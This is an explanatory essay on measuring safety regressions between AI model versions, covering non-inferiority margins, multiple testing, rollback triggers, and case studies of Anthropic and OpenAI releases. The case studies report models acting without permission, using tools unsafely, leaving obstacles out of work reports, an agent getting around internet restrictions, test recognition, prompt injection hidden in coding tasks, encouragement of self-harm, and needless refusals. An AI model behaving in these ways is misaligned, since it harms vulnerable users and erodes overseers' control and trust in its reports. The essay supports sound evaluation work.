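Anthropic's election test includes 300 legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of them, or one request, while Haiku 4.5 refused none, a difference it describes as within the margin of error. That is true, but a much larger increase would also have been within it. If Haiku 5.5 had refused four requests (1.3%) and Haiku 4.5 had still refused none, a one-sided paired test would have given a *p* of 1/16, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

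### Setting a margin first

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the candidate is not much worse than the current version. Medical researchers use the same kind of test to compare a cheaper or gentler treatment with the standard one. The developer decides in advance on the largest worsening it would tolerate, called the margin. The candidate passes only if the whole confidence interval for the worsening lies below that margin.

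Suppose the current model gives dangerous advice about medicines in 40 of every 100,000 replies, and the developer sets a margin of 10 per 100,000. If *b* is the number of prefixes on which only the candidate gave harmful advice, *c* the number on which only the current model did, and *N* the number of prefixes, the 95% interval for the change is roughly:

(*b* − *c* ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c*)) / *N*

The table applies this to three made-up runs, each with a different candidate:

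| Prefixes | *b* | *c* | Change per 100,000, with 95% interval | Significantly worse? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 | 22 | +6 (−7.9 to +19.9) | No | Not shown |
| 1,000,000 | 240 | 220 | +2 (−2.2 to +6.2) | No | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 265 | 215 | +5 (+0.7 to +9.3) | Yes | Yes |

With 100,000 prefixes, the difference is not significant, but the harm rate could have risen by half, so the candidate fails. In the last row, the candidate is almost certainly worse, but it passes because the increase is smaller than the developer had agreed to accept.

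The margin has to be above zero, because otherwise a candidate exactly as safe as the current model would pass only about 2.5% of the time. Tolerating a rise of 5 per 100,000 may still seem indefensible, since on a service that sends 100 million replies a day it means 5,000 more pieces of dangerous advice daily. But the ordinary test also tolerates some worsening, without requiring the developer to specify how much.

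Small regressions can also add up. If five updates in a row each raise the rate by 9 per 100,000 and still pass, the rate will more than double, from 40 to 85. The developer should therefore also compare every candidate with a fixed older version, or set a ceiling on the rate.

Whether a new version counts as a regression can depend on the baseline. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 with an automated attacker that hid instructions in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and none for Mythos Preview, an earlier model that was never on claude.ai. Mythos 5 therefore did much better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it didn't expect the regression to matter against real attackers, though it was investigating. That may well be right, but it would be easier to believe if Anthropic had set a limit on acceptable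 regression before the test and published it.

A margin also can't correct for a biased scanner. The style change in the earlier example added about 20 false alarms per 100,000 replies, twice the margin used here, so people should check the flips before the developer applies the margin.

### Tighter margins for worse harms

A developer might accept a few more needless refusals but hardly any more encouragement of self-harm. The table shows possible margins and, for each one, the number of prefixes needed to give an equally safe candidate an 80% chance of passing. These counts are for the case where random flips between two equally safe versions are 1.2 times as common as the harm.

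| Behaviour | Current rate per 100,000 | Margin per 100,000 | Prefixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 100 | 25 | 150,000 |
| Dangerous advice about medicines | 40 | 10 | 376,000 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 1 | 0.1 | 94 million |

A shadow run is least able to enforce the strictest margin, because that margin applies to the rarest behaviour. For self-harm, the developer has to set a margin on a test where the risk comes up often, such as simulated conversations with a user in distress. Passing would show that the candidate handles those conversations about as well as the current model does, but not how often it will fail with real users.

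### Testing twenty categories at once

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that an unchanged model raises at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each category is then flagged only if its *p* is below 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. However, the stricter threshold misses more regressions. A regression that the 5% threshold would catch 80% of the time is caught only 37% of the time, and getting back to 80% takes a little over twice as many replies.

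That is a poor tradeoff for a safety test, since a false alarm takes some hours of reading to resolve while a missed regression reaches users. It seems better to use the 5% threshold to decide what to investigate, then test the flagged categories again on new prefixes. An unchanged category would fail both tests only 0.25% of the time, the same as with the correction, and the two tests would catch the regression in the example 64% of the time instead of 37%. The developer needs a second run only after an alarm, although with 20 categories there will usually be at least one alarm.

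Requiring a candidate to pass a non-inferiority test in all 20 categories protects users without a correction for multiple tests, but it blocks too many good versions. An equally safe candidate with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% would take about 2.3 times as many prefixes.

### What to do after an alarm

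The developer first checks whether the alarm is real by having people read the flips blind and by comparing the current model's two runs for signs of a faulty grader or test environment. If the regression still appears real after both checks, the developer has to choose a repair.

Retraining changes the model itself, so it helps in every product that uses the model, but it is slow, partly because the developer has to test the result again. A change to the system prompt can take effect the same day, but only in products that use that prompt.

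A filter can confine the repair to one subject. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, plus classifiers that detect subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. In effect, this rolls back the update for a single request. A developer could do the same for any subject where the candidate had become worse, if a classifier could detect that subject reliably.

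Developers can also restrict a change to certain users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, without adding refusals for everyone else. Mythos 5 was released only to vetted partners. If no repair is good enough, the developer can cancel the release and keep the current model in service.

### Fable 5 and conversations about self-harm

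Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 despite finding that it had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The evidence came from simulated conversations and review by the company's policy experts. Anthropic doesn't attribute the finding to mirrored traffic. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout:

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
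|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 70% ± 13 | Not offered |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% ± 10 | 85% ± 7 |
| Fable 5 | 58% ± 14 | 96% ± 6 |

If these are the usual 95% margins, the change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on the API was between a fall of 20 percentage points and a rise of 14. Even the 12-point drop from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a regression, could be due to chance. Margins this wide probably come from testing about 50 conversations per model. Showing that Fable 5 was no more than five points worse than Opus 4.8 would take about 1,500 conversations per model.

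The experts' reading strengthened the case. They found that the new model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, more often than Mythos Preview did. Clinicians dispute this kind of advice. The new model was also more likely to describe a user's distress with a diagnosis the user hadn't mentioned, such as depression. A developer who waited for a significant score before acting would have ignored these findings.

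Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt before release. The change made both faults less common and partly reduced a third, in which the model endorsed avoiding professional help. It did less to stop the model from agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope. Anthropic may address that fault in later training.

Fable 5's 96% on claude.ai is good evidence that the chat product did not get worse, since Opus 4.8 scored 85% there. But it doesn't measure how much the new wording helped, because the API test had no system prompt and Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5 with the old wording. Fable 5 also refused more harmless requests on claude.ai (0.49%) than on the API (0.01%), although Opus 4.8 had refused the same share on claude.ai.

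The fix did not cover products that other companies build on the API. Anthropic encouraged those companies to add similar safeguards wherever users may be in distress, so someone using another company's companionship app has them only if that company added them. This made releasing Fable 5 easier to defend on claude.ai than on the API.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

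Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when doing so was unsafe. It had also become less "lazy", or less likely to give up on hard tasks. The two changes may be connected, since the persistence that makes a model more useful can also lead it to act without permission. A separate margin for each category would have shown this trade-off.

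Very little of the evidence is public. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without the scores, outsiders can't judge how large the regression was or whether it was statistically convincing. None of these accounts mentions a shadow run. OpenAI says the training incident of 20 September, in which an agent got around its internet restrictions, involved a different model, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence about this one.

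OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI also says it found that both models resisted jailbreaks less well, and so adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. It therefore released models with a reporting fault that resembles one of its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder this time, but without published margins nobody outside the company can tell whether the standard changed.

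### Releasing in stages and measuring again

A staged release limits the damage if the decision to release was wrong. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days. This helps control who gets a dangerous capability first, but it is less useful for detecting regressions in everyday chat, because those organisations are unlikely to resemble ordinary users. Releasing first to a small random share of users would give a fairer comparison.

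The developer should also agree on rollback triggers, results that lead staff to restore the old version without debating the decision again. Suppose the candidate answers 1% of 100 million daily replies, and a random comparison group of the same size stays on the old version. With an accurate scanner, a rise in dangerous medical advice from 40 to 50 per 100,000 replies would appear after one day as about 500 cases, against 400 in the comparison group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 days.

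Checking every day again creates the problem of multiple tests. With a 5% threshold, two weeks of separate daily tests would give an unchanged model a 51% chance of triggering a rollback, so the daily threshold has to be much stricter. For harms too rare to measure as a rate, one confirmed case should at least prompt an urgent review. The old version also has to stay ready to run. When OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, restoring the old version took about a day.

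Repeating the shadow run's measurements on real replies after release checks whether the release decision was right. OpenAI's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, which would turn a rate of 40 per 100,000 into 60. That error of 20 is twice the margin used here. Comparing two simulated versions should cancel some of the error, but passing before release still shows only that the candidate stayed within the margin under test conditions. Repeating the measurements matters more for a model that can recognise tests, and OpenAI reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

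### Rules for updated models

Some developers publish new safety tests even when an updated model keeps its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published for an October update to two existing models, covers subjects including jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and deception.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that covers only the most advanced models, those that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign this chapter agree to reassess the model and update its safety report when they have reasonable grounds to think that their case that its risks are acceptable no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what it can do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before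 putting the changed model on the market.

The code does not specify how much worse an update may be. It also mainly covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a rise in needless refusals or bad advice about medicines would probably not require a new report. The developer still sets the standard for most regressions that a shadow run can detect.
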